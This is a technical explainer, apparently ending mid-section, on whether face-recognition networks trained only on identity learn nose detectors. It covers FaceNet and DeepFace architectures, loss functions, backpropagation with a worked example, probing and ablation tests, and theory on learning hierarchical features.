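# Learned sub-goals in vision models: why a face-recognition network might learn to detect noses

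## What a face-recognition network is trained to do

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on many examples. Face-recognition networks are neural networks that tell people apart in photographs. They are trained on photographs labelled with each person's identity, usually without labels for eyes, mouths or noses. Such a network may still learn to detect noses as an intermediate step, if noses help distinguish one person from another. "Learned sub-goal" is a loose name for a skill that a network acquires because it serves the task the network was trained on. The name does not imply that the network wants anything. Whether face networks contain nose detectors is an open empirical question. Answering it requires knowing something about what these networks compute and what their training optimises,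 and defining "nose detector" strictly enough to test.

### From a photograph to an embedding

Google's FaceNet system is a convenient example because Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) published the size of every layer. A separate program first finds the face in a photograph and crops tightly around it. In one version, the crop is 220 by 220 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the network takes 145,200 numbers as input.

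The first layer contains 64 units. Each unit has a filter, which is a 7-by-7 patch of weights for each of the three colours, or 147 weights in all. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter two pixels and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole image. Each unit therefore outputs a 110-by-110 map of numbers, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. In the first layers these patterns are simple. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), which presents a Facebook system with a similar front end, describes them as edges and texture.

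Later layers repeat the operation on the maps from the layer below instead of on pixels, so their units can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling steps between some of the layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In FaceNet, the maps shrink from 110 numbers across to 55, then 28, 14 and 7, while the number of maps rises from 64 to 384 and then falls to 256. Each cell in the final maps corresponds to a stretch of the photograph about 31 pixels wide, though its value depends on a wider area. If a face network has a nose detector, the later of these layers are a natural place to look for it, because a unit there draws on enough of the picture to take in a nose, and its map still shows roughly where the pattern was.

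The last few layers are fully connected, so each unit computes a single number from all the numbers in the layer below. FaceNet ends with 128 such numbers, rescaled so that their squares add up to one, and this list is the embedding. FaceNet has 22 layers and about 140 million weights.

An embedding is of no use alone. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes both embeddings and takes the squared distance between them:

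$$D(x_1, x_2) = \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$. The distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for opposite ones. The system treats two images as the same person if their distance is below a chosen threshold, and as different people if it is above. In each of ten rounds, Schroff and colleagues set the threshold on part of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, and tested on the rest. The best threshold was 1.242 in nine of the rounds, and the system classified 99.63% of the pairs correctly. Because every embedding has length one, the distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, so a threshold of 1.242 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. Many other systems compare the cosine directly, which is equivalent.

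The two photographs can show people who did not appear in training. To be useful in practice, the embedding has to place these strangers' faces sensibly too.

### The two training objectives

The training objective is what training adjusts the network to do better, in this case telling identities apart. In practice, engineers write down a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and lower it by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Face recognition mostly uses two kinds of loss.

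One treats the task as classification over a fixed list of people. Taigman and colleagues used 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people and gave their network a final layer with one output per person. A function called softmax turns the outputs $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right person, $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_h e^{o_h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

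A network's loss is about 8.3 if it spreads its probability evenly over 4,030 people, and about 0.1 if it puts 90% on the right person. After training, engineers remove the final layer, because its outputs refer only to those 4,030 people, and keep the layer beneath it as the embedding.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, give this loss a geometric reading. The final layer holds one list of weights per person, $W_j$, which acts as a template for that person's face. If embeddings and templates all have length one, the output for person $j$ is just the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and the template. Lowering the loss then means turning each embedding towards its own person's template and away from everyone else's. ArcFace makes the task harder on purpose by adding a margin $m$ to the angle with the correct template:

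$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The constant $s$ only sets the scale. With $m$ at 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, a photograph that is already closer to the right template than to any other still produces a noticeable loss until it is closer by a clear margin. Deng and colleagues report that the angle between an embedding and its own template fell from about 90 degrees to about 30 during training. Variants of this loss remain in use, and *ExpFace* (2025) proposes another way to insert the margin.

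The triplet loss of FaceNet does without the list of people. It takes three photographs at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that shows the same person, and a negative $n$ that shows someone else. It then compares two distances:

$$L = \sum \left[ \lVert f(a) - f(p) \rVert^2 - \lVert f(a) - f(n) \rVert^2 + \alpha \right]_+$$

The bracket with the plus sign equals zero when its content is negative. Schroff and colleagues set the margin $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose the two photographs of one person lie 0.5 apart and the stranger lies 0.6 from the anchor. The loss is $0.5 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1$, so training will pull the matching pair together and push the stranger away. If the stranger were 0.9 from the anchor, the loss would be zero and the triplet would contribute nothing to training. Most triplets already have zero loss, so much of the work in FaceNet went into finding hard ones within each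 batch of about 1,800 photographs.

Researchers disagree about which loss is better. Schroff and colleagues objected that classification is indirect, since it trains the network on a list of known people and the engineer has to hope that the embedding works for others. Deng and colleagues objected that the number of possible triplets grows too quickly as the data grow, and in their comparison a margin between photographs and templates worked better than a margin within triplets. The dispute hardly matters for the question of noses, because both losses are calculated from embeddings, identities and a margin or a template, with no term for a nose or any other part of the face. A nose detector can help a network reduce its loss, but it isn't required, since a network that produced the same embeddings from eyebrows and jawlines alone would have the same loss.

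### Parts chosen by hand and parts left to training

In early face-recognition programs, by contrast, programmers specified which facial features to find. *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (Kanade, 1973) describes separate routines for finding the eye corners, nostrils, mouth and chin in a photograph. The nostril routine took two small areas where earlier steps had placed the nose, set a brightness threshold in each to keep only the darkest points, and marked the centre of the largest dark patch. The program then calculated 16 measurements from the located points, most of them ratios of distances, and looked for the stored face with the most similar set.

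Kanade tested the program on 20 people, using two photographs of each taken a month apart. It identified 9 or 10 of them using all 16 measurements, and at best 15 after he dropped three unreliable ones. We know the program represents noses because Kanade built the nostrils into it. Its failures were also easy to trace. Kanade noted that it was "not taught that people may wear glasses", and the part that locates facial features succeeded on only two of 77 photographs of people wearing them, usually going wrong at the eyes.

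DeepFace falls between the two approaches. Before a learned network processes the photograph, other software finds six points on the face, including the tip of the nose, and then 67 more, and uses them to warp the photograph into a standard frontal view. Taigman and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on Labeled Faces in the Wild. A single network with full alignment reached 97.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 87.9% without any alignment, and to 91.4% when they kept the alignment but replaced the network with a conventional hand-designed description of the face.

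Some face networks learn with help from people who know what a nose is. The loss in DeepFace has no term for noses, but its designers had already located the nose and moved it to a fixed place. ArcFace also uses five facial points to position its crops. FaceNet had less of this help, since it adjusted only the position and scale of the crop during training. Alignment makes it harder to find a nose detector inside the network later, because when every nose is in the middle of the picture, a unit that responds to the middle is easy to mistake for one.

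### Present, used, pursued

The phrase "learned sub-goal" conflates three claims that need different evidence: that information about noses is present somewhere in the network, that the network uses this information to reach its output, and that the network pursues nose detection as an aim of its own.

Presence is the easiest to show. Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a network's internal activity to find out what information is there. A typical probe takes the numbers $h$ from one layer, multiplies each by a weight, and checks whether the total $w \cdot h$ passes a threshold, leaving the network unchanged. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a network trained only to identify people. The researchers rendered 140 laser-scanned heads from five viewpoints under two kinds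 of lighting and trained linear classifiers on the network's embeddings. The classifiers identified gender correctly 98.2% of the time and lighting 95.2% of the time, and estimated viewpoint to within about 6 degrees on average.

Nobody had trained the network to report any of these. The embedding retains information even about lighting, although a network that identifies people well should give nearly the same answer in any light. A probe that finds noses would therefore show that the embedding contains information about noses, but not whether the network uses it.

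A second study by some of the same researchers, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), examined the 512 units in the top layer of a face network one at a time. Differences in gender explained less than half a percent of the variation in an average unit, yet a linear classifier using all 512 units identified gender correctly 91% of the time. Identity, gender and viewpoint each contributed to every unit. Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning lies in directions, that is, in weighted combinations of units. The weights $w$ of a probe define such a direction. A network might likewise have a direction for noses without having a single unit for them, although neither study looked for noses. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, are more sceptical. They take FaceNet as an example of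 a system that fits its data by brute force, and warn that searching so large a network for a few features that are meaningful to humans may mislead researchers.

An intermediate feature is any property of the input that the network computes on the way to its output. To show that the network uses such a feature, researchers have to disturb it and see whether the output changes. The feature counts as a sub-skill only if it passes this kind of test.

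To pursue a goal, a system must also select among possible actions according to whether they achieve it, and find another way when the first one fails. A face-recognition network takes in an image, computes its layers once and outputs an embedding. It has no actions to choose from, so even a perfect nose detector inside it would be a step in a calculation. Claims about goals apply only to systems that act, and they require a different kind of evidence.

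### Tests for a nose detector

Here, a nose detector is a unit or direction that responds more to noses than to other parts of the face, wherever the nose appears in the image. Two tests follow from this definition, and a third checks whether the network uses the detector.

A selective nose detector should respond more to noses than to eyes, mouths, ears and chins, across many people and in different lighting. It should also respond more to noses than to things that merely share some property with a nose. Kanade's nostril routine lacks this selectivity because it finds dark patches, which are nostrils only because the rest of the program directs it to the right place.

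If a nose moves in the image, a nose detector's response should move with it, and an eye or a patch of cheek in the nose's old place should not trigger it. Layers like those in FaceNet apply the same filter everywhere, so a filter that picks out noses in one place will do so in others. For DeepFace, Taigman and colleagues assumed that alignment fixes the position of each facial region, and they gave three layers a separate set of filters for every location. Each filter in those layers receives only one part of the image, so it could respond only to noses during training and still fail to respond when the nose moves elsewhere.

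Silencing the unit, or removing the direction from the layer's activity $h$, should make the network worse at telling people apart, and the loss of accuracy should be larger than for a random unit or direction. For a direction $w$ of length one, removal means replacing $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which leaves everything else in the layer unchanged.

Both small and large effects in this last test need careful interpretation. Parde and colleagues deleted units at random from their 512 and measured identification on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was about 1.0 with all the units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. In a network that spreads identity so widely, silencing a real nose detector might barely change the score, so a small effect is weak evidence that the network ignores noses. A large effect can also mislead, because a unit that responds to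 noses may carry other information about the person. One check is to repeat the experiment on photographs in which something covers the nose. If the unit contributes to recognition by detecting noses, silencing it should make little difference on those photographs.

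## How training on identity alone can produce a nose detector

The losses in face recognition have no term for noses, so if training produces a nose detector, it must do so by reducing mistakes about identity. Those mistakes are measured at the output, while a detector would sit several layers earlier. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, including the weights in those earlier layers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that this procedure can lead hidden units, the units between input and output, to represent useful features that nobody specified.

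### How an error reaches a hidden unit

After the network has processed a photograph, the training program works backwards from the loss. It first calculates how slightly raising each output would change the loss. With the softmax loss, this error signal is $p_k - 1$ for the right person and $p_k$ for everyone else, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to person $k$. A negative signal means raising the output would lower the loss. If the right person gets a probability of 10%, that output has an error signal of −0.9, and the signals of the other outputs add up to 0.9.

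A hidden unit has no correct value to compare with its own, so the program uses the chain rule from calculus. Let $h_i$ be the output of hidden unit $i$, $z_j$ the total input to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $w_{ji}$ the weight of the connection between them. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\, w_{ji}$$

The program takes the error signal of every unit that $i$ feeds into, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results, so each connection passes back error in proportion to its weight. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that the amount of computation in the backward pass grows in the same way as in the forward pass. The method is therefore practical even for a network with 140 million weights.

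Each weight coming into the hidden unit then changes in proportion to the unit's error signal multiplied by the input on that connection. In a network like FaceNet, where units replace negative totals with zero, a photograph that leaves a unit at zero doesn't change that unit's incoming weights, so the unit learns only from images it responds to.

For a unit just below the softmax outputs, the formula simplifies to

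$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k p_k W_k - W_y$$

Here $W_k$ is the weight from the unit to person $k$'s output, and $y$ is the correct person. Suppose the unit responds slightly more to wide noses, and its weight is +1 for a wide-nosed person and −1 for a narrow-nosed one. Given a photograph of the wide-nosed person, the network assigns 90% probability to the other. The signal is $(0.1 - 0.9) - 1 = -1.8$, so training will make the unit respond more strongly to the patterns in that photograph. Mistaking the narrow-nosed person for the wide-nosed one would instead weaken its response to the patterns in that person's photograph. Over many photographs, the effects of patterns that vary with the lighting tend to cancel out, while the effects of patterns that regularly appear with the wide-nosed person accumulate.

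### A worked example

A very small network shows how this process builds on itself. Suppose it has to tell two people apart, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other. It has two inputs, each also +1 or −1. Nose width, $x_1$, matches $y$ in 90% of photographs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Lighting, $x_2$, has no correlation with either $y$ or $x_1$. All three variables take each value half of the time. One hidden unit computes $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the output is $vh$, and the loss is half the mean squared error:

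$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{(y - vh)^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - 1.6\,v w_1 + v^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\right]$$

The derivatives with respect to the three weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -v(0.8 - v w_1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = v^2 w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -0.8\,w_1 + v(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

All the weights start at 0.1. The derivative for $w_1$ is then $-0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.01) = -0.079$. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative times the step size, here 0.5, so $w_1$ rises by 0.0395 to 0.1395. By the same calculation $w_2$ falls to 0.0995 and $v$ rises to 0.139. Further steps give the following values:

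| Step | $w_1$ (nose width) | $w_2$ (lighting) | $v$ (output weight) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.097 | 0.266 | 0.446 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 0.087 | 0.482 | 0.341 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.062 | 0.745 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.018 | 0.887 | 0.180 |

Growth in either of the weights $w_1$ and $v$ speeds up growth in the other. The derivative for $w_1$ contains $v$, so the unit becomes sensitive to nose width faster when the output depends more on the unit. The derivative for $v$ contains $w_1$, so the output's dependence on the unit grows faster when the unit carries more information about identity. Both weights grow by about 40% in each of the first few steps, which is the step size multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, they would grow by about 20%. Growth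 slows as $v w_1$ approaches 0.8, because the remaining error then no longer correlates with nose width. The loss levels off at 0.18 rather than zero because nose width matches the wrong person in a tenth of the photographs. The weight on lighting shrinks because lighting only adds noise to the output.

If $v$ starts at zero, $w_1$ and $w_2$ receive no signal, however useful the unit might be. The unit can still recover in this example because it already responds a little to nose width, so $v$ rises to 0.04 in the first step and $w_1$ begins to grow in the second. If $w_1$ also starts at zero, none of the weights ever change. If $v$ starts at −0.1 instead, the first step cuts $w_1$ from 0.1 to 0.0595, because the unit's response to nose width pushes the output in the wrong direction.

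Rumelhart and colleagues explain that hidden units starting with identical weights would receive identical error signals and could never learn to detect different features. Engineers start training from small random weights partly to avoid this. Which unit in a face network comes to respond to noses, if any does, therefore depends partly on chance.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in a broad class of networks with one hidden layer. A unit with tiny weights grows at a rate that depends on how well its output correlates with the remaining error. The loss hardly changes until the unit is large enough to affect the output, and then drops quickly. In the example, the loss falls by 0.007 in the first step and by 0.073 in the sixth. Starting from weights of 0.001 would add about 14 steps with almost no visible progress. Kunin and colleagues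 prove that their description becomes exact only for one simple kind of linear network. It is harder to establish the formal conditions under which a deep network learns a feature.

The example leaves out the difficult part of face recognition because it supplies nose width as an input, whereas no pixel in a photograph gives the width of the nose. Given nose width, the network doesn't even need the hidden unit, since a single weight of 0.8 from $x_1$ to the output would work just as well.

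### Why measuring a nose may require finding it

The width of a nose is the distance between its two sides, so the network has to combine several pixels to measure it. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on a task with the same property: deciding whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input gives any evidence about that. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, each labelled only as symmetrical or not, the network had solved the task with two hidden units. Each unit's weights for inputs in mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out to zero.

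Noses also appear in different places. Suppose the nose is equally likely to be at any of $N$ places in the picture, and every other place gives a random reading of +1 or −1 unrelated to identity. A unit that reads one fixed place will find the nose there in only one photograph out of $N$, so the correlation of its reading with identity falls from 0.8 to $0.8/N$. Even if the network adds up the readings from all the places with the best possible weights, its loss can fall only to $0.5 - 0.32/N$. This is 0.34 with two places and 0.497, barely better than guessing, with 100. A network that finds the nose and takes the reading there can still get down to 0.18. Finding the nose therefore lowers the identity loss by up to $0.32(1 - 1/N)$ in this example.

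A network could find and measure a nose in the same step. One filter could respond to wide noses and another to narrow ones, and a pooling layer could keep each filter's strongest response, wherever in the image it occurred. Neither filter would respond to every nose, but a direction that added their responses would come closer to the definition of a nose detector.

Convolution makes this kind of search easier because it applies the same filter at every position. If each position had its own filter, each filter would have to learn what a nose looks like from the small share of photographs in which a nose appeared there. Instead, the training program adds up the weight changes from every position and applies the total to the shared filter, so a nose anywhere in the picture contributes to the same detector. Rumelhart and colleagues used this method to train a network to tell a block letter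 T from a block letter C in any position and four orientations. Each hidden unit received a 3-by-3 patch of the image, and all the units had to have the same weights.

Sharing filters across positions also saves many weights. A layer with separate filters for every position in a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176 sets of them (Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*). Taigman and colleagues write that they could use position-specific layers in DeepFace only because they had so much labelled data.

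### One detector for thousands of people

A real face network has to distinguish thousands of people. It could in principle learn a different nose template for each person, but it has much less to learn if they all share one nose-width unit. Each person's output then needs only one weight from that unit, which is positive for a wide nose, negative for a narrow one and near zero if the width varies between photographs. The training program computes the unit's error signal by adding up the errors from every person's output, so thousands of outputs contribute to training the same unit.

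Nose width alone can't identify a person, but a combination of features can distinguish many people. Twelve independent features with two values each can distinguish $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ people, slightly more than the 4,030 in DeepFace's training data. Real facial features are neither independent nor limited to two values, so this only gives a sense of scale. A narrow layer also forces a network to reuse its units. When Rumelhart and colleagues made a network pass eight patterns through three hidden units, it learned a different combination of values for each pattern. Similarly, the 128 numbers in a FaceNet embedding have to represent every person the system will ever encounter.

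An experiment with family trees in the 1986 *Nature* paper is the closest parallel to learning facial features from identities alone. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit and a separate output unit, so the data contained nothing about them except their names. The information about the input person had to pass through six hidden units. After training, one of these units mainly separated English people from Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as their Italian counterpart. Trained on 100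 of the 104 possible facts, the network answered the remaining four correctly.

Like the generation unit, a nose-width unit would describe something many people share and would apply to people outside the training data. The family network's problem was much simpler, though, because it did not have to detect features across changes in position and lighting. Rumelhart and colleagues could also find its features by inspecting a handful of weights.

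Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, give a mathematical reason to expect sharing. They studied networks in which signals can travel from input to output by many routes, and showed that weights lying on more routes learn faster, all else being equal. In one simulation, they connected seven groups of inputs to seven groups of outputs through a common hidden layer and trained 28 of the 49 possible pairings. The weights in the middle lay on all 28 trained routes, while the weights for any one input or output group lay on only four. The middle weights grew larger by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. The network learned to represent each item the same way whichever input group it arrived through, and it also produced correct outputs for the 21 untrained pairings.

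A nose filter in a face network lies on routes from every position in the image to every identity, so by this reasoning it should be learned faster than a filter that helps identify only one person. The comparison is loose because Saxe and colleagues chose by hand which routes would be open for each example, and their networks were otherwise linear, whereas a face network has to learn both the features and when to use them.

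### What happens when every face is aligned

The argument that a network has to find the nose assumes that the nose's position varies between photographs. In the earlier example, finding it has no benefit when $N = 1$. Engineers bring most face-recognition systems closer to this case by aligning the photographs. *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning* (2015) contrasts faces with ordinary objects, which are not well aligned in photographs. If the nose is always in the same place, a filter applied there can measure it without distinguishing a nose from anything else.

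Alignment weakens the case for a selective detector even in a convolutional network. The fully connected layers at the end of a network like FaceNet can give a different weight to each cell of the final maps. If noses always fall in the central cells, those layers can assign zero weight to a filter's responses everywhere else, so false alarms near the eyes or mouth will not affect the output. A filter that responds to any pair of dark spots, like Kanade's nostril routine, might then work as well as one that responds only to noses.

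*Sparsifying Neural Network Connections for Face Recognition* (2015) describes a network that, like DeepFace, is built around fixed positions. It replaces the last two convolutional layers with layers that have separate filters for each position, so that it can learn different features in different parts of the face. The network reached 98.95% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, so high accuracy in face recognition evidently doesn't require a filter that can find noses anywhere.

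Elsayed and colleagues tested the effect of alignment, although their networks classified gender rather than identity. On roughly aligned photographs of celebrities, a small convolutional network was right 96.66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.31% when its last convolutional layer had separate filters at every position, and to 97.73% when each position used its own blend of a few shared filters. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles with little alignment, separate filters at every position reduced accuracy from 78.80% to 71.86%.

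The researchers then undid the alignment by placing each face at a random position in a larger image filled with noise. The network with fixed blends became less accurate. A variant that computed its blend of filters after processing the image was largely unaffected, and the filters it used varied with the face's position. Training had thus taught it to locate faces because this helped it classify gender. However, it located the whole face, and Elsayed and colleagues had given it a component designed to select filters by position. The result therefore supports the general mechanism more than it supports nose detectors in particular.

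The objection also matters more for some systems than others. It is strongest for DeepFace, with its frontal warp, and weakest for FaceNet, with its lightly adjusted crops. Simple alignment leaves some variation in the nose's position, because the tip shifts relative to the eyes when a person turns their head. Taigman and colleagues measured 94.3% accuracy when they only shifted, rotated and scaled the photographs, 2.7 points lower than with the full warp. The remaining movement was evidently large enough to affect a network with position-specific filters, and a convolutional network may benefit from learning where the nose is.

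### Other solutions with the same loss

Even when faces do move, gradient descent may or may not produce a nose detector. The networks that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to tell T from C arrived at several different solutions. In some, the shared filter responded to the protruding end of the T. In the most common solution, every hidden unit stayed on unless part of a letter fell within its patch. No hidden unit detected either letter, but because a T is less compact than a C, the T switched off 21 units and the C only 20, and the output unit could use that difference to tell them apart. A face network could likewise tell people apart by some overall property of the image that happens to vary with their noses.

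A network can also use noses without having a unit for them. In the worked example, one hidden unit could carry all the information about nose width, or ten units could carry a tenth each, and the loss would be the same. Units can also mix features. Suppose $x_3$ describes the eyebrows, and two hidden units compute $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_1 - x_3$. Neither measures the nose alone, but their sum is $2x_1$, so later layers can recover nose width exactly. If the loss is the same either way, nothing in it favors separate units for separate features. Rumelhart and colleagues found that hidden units usually had no simple individual meaning, especially in networks with more units than the task required. Parde and colleagues later found the same kind of mixing in the top layer of a face network. The mechanism therefore gives more reason to look for a nose direction than for a single nose unit.

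Finally, the network may get the information it needs from another feature. Suppose it has already learned to use eyebrow shape fully, and that eyebrow shape, like nose width, has a correlation of 0.8 with identity. If the correlation between eyebrow shape and nose width is 0.9, the remaining correlation between nose width and identity that can drive learning is $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, a tenth of its original value. A nose-width unit would start to grow at about 4% per step instead of 40%. The same rule would strengthen a misleading cue if it correlated with identity in the training photographs. Taigman and colleagues believed that the area between the eyes and the eyebrows is much better for telling people apart than the area between the nose and the mouth. If a network learns the upper face first, it will then learn to use the nose only for differences between people that the upper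 face doesn't capture.

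## Which intermediate features theory says a deep network will learn

A face-recognition network has to build any measurement of the nose from pixels over several layers, and identity labels don't specify the intermediate steps. For some artificial tasks, theorists have worked out which steps a deep network will learn and how many examples it needs. None of these tasks uses photographs of faces, so the results apply to noses only as far as faces resemble the artificial data.

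### Classes made of parts

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks. The paper's example is a picture that contains a face, a body and a background. The face contains ears, a mouth, eyes and a nose, and each of these consists of simpler features such as edges. The artificial tasks have the same structure but use strings of symbols instead of pictures.

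A program generates each example from the top down, starting with one of $n_c$ classes. Each class has $m$ interchangeable versions, each a list of $s$ parts, and the program picks one at random. Every part also has $m$ versions, each a list of $s$ smaller parts, and the program again picks one for each part. After $L$ levels it has a string of $s^L$ symbols. The network receives only this string and the class. The program draws the lists of versions at random once and keeps them fixed for the whole task. No list of smaller parts can stand for two different parts.

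Suppose there are 10 classes, eight versions of everything and three levels, and each part consists of two smaller ones. A string then has $2^3 = 8$ symbols. To produce it, the program makes one choice at the top level, two at the next and four at the last, so each class has $8^7$ possible strings, or about 2.1 million. A network that treated every string as a separate case would need to see a large share of the 21 million strings in all ten classes. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed far fewer. Their measurements fit the formula

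$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

where $P^*$ is the number of training examples at which the error on new strings falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. Here it gives $10 \times 8^3 = 5{,}120$ examples, or one in 4,096 of the possible strings. The formula is a fit to experiments, supported by a statistical argument that is most accurate when $m$ is large.

### How correlation reveals interchangeable versions

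The statistical argument is that a network can learn from how often small patches of the string, such as its first two symbols, occur with each class. Suppose each level has a vocabulary of $v = 10$ symbols. Then 80 pairs can occur in the first two places, because each of the 10 parts one level up has eight versions. Three choices among eight versions lead from the class to the first two symbols, so each class has $8^3 = 512$ routes, an average of 6.4 for each of the 80 pairs. Since the rules are random, the number of routes typically differs from this average by $\sqrt{6.4} \approx 2.5$, or 40%. Among strings with a given pair, the share belonging to a given class therefore typically differs by about 4 percentage points from the 10% expected by chance.

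Interchangeable pairs, which stand for the same part, have the same class frequencies because they are related to the class only through that part. If strings with one of these pairs belong to class 3 in 14% of cases, so do strings with any of the other seven. Pairs that stand for different parts almost always have different class frequencies. A network can therefore group the pairs that stand for the same part by comparing how often each pair occurs with each class, without labels for the parts.

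In a small training set, these frequencies are noisy. With $P$ examples, about $P/800$ belong to a given class and have a given pair in the first two places. Chance changes this count by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{P/800}$. With 512 examples the noise is about 125%, three times the signal, and with 51,200 it is 12.5%, about a third of the signal. The two are equal at 5,120 examples. In general, setting the signal equal to the noise gives

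$$\left(\frac{m^L}{m v}\right)^{-1/2} = \left(\frac{P}{n_c\, m v}\right)^{-1/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = n_c\, m^L$$

The vocabulary size $v$ cancels out, and in the experiments it made no difference either.

Gradient descent can make this comparison. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives a single patch of the string. After the first training step, a hidden unit's response to the patch $\mu$ changes in proportion to

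$$\sum_{\alpha} a_\alpha \left( \frac{N(\mu, \alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\frac{N(\mu)}{P} \right)$$

Here $N(\mu, \alpha)$ is the number of training examples in class $\alpha$ that contain patch $\mu$, $N(\mu)$ is the number across all classes, and $a_\alpha$ is the weight from the unit to the output for class $\alpha$. The unit becomes more responsive to patches that occur unusually often with the classes it supports. Interchangeable patches have the same expected counts, so with enough examples the unit comes to respond to them equally.

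The researchers then tested whether complete networks learn the same groups. They trained convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy, replaced every patch of a string with a randomly chosen interchangeable one, and measured how much each layer's activity changed relative to the difference between two unrelated strings. The effect of the swap dropped sharply once the training set reached about $n_c m^L$ examples. Swapping versions of the smallest parts made little difference from the second layer up, and swapping versions of the next larger parts made little difference from the third layer up. The networks had therefore learned which patches were equivalent at each level, although they were trained only on class labels.

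Depth was essential to this result. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible strings. Deep networks also did badly when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them so that their features barely changed.

### Proofs for several layers

The counting argument covers one layer and one training step. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that a convolutional network with as many layers as the hierarchy can learn the whole task. It needs roughly $m^L$ examples, apart from factors that are small in the cases they study, and a manageable number of training steps. Their procedure first trains the bottom layer to predict the class from one patch of the string. It then fixes that layer's weights, passes its outputs through a fixed set of random nonlinear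 functions and trains the next layer on the results. Only the top layer makes its prediction from the whole string.

In this proof, each layer learns to turn a patch into a list of class probabilities. Interchangeable patches get nearly the same list, so the next layer can treat them as the same symbol. The signal is weakest at the lowest level, where many random choices separate a patch from the class. With eight interchangeable versions, the signal grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ at each higher level. The smallest parts therefore determine how many examples the network needs.

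The proof assumes that the engineer knows how many symbols make up a patch and has built the network to match. It also assumes that no patch is too rare, that no patch can stand for two parts, and that patches standing for different parts have noticeably different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules usually meet these conditions in one range of settings. They prove that deep networks succeed, but so far only experiments and heuristic arguments support the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

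The symbols in these tasks are discrete, whereas the width of a nose varies continuously. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied continuous data. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The label depends on $r$ hidden features, each a weighted sum $z_i$ of the inputs, which combine into a single number $h$:

$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\sum_{i=1}^{r} p(z_i), \qquad y = g(h)$$

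Here $p$ is a fixed polynomial and $g$ is a fixed function. In the main example, $p$ is a cubic, $g$ is an S-shaped curve, and $r = \sqrt{d}$, so 10,000 inputs give 100 hidden features.

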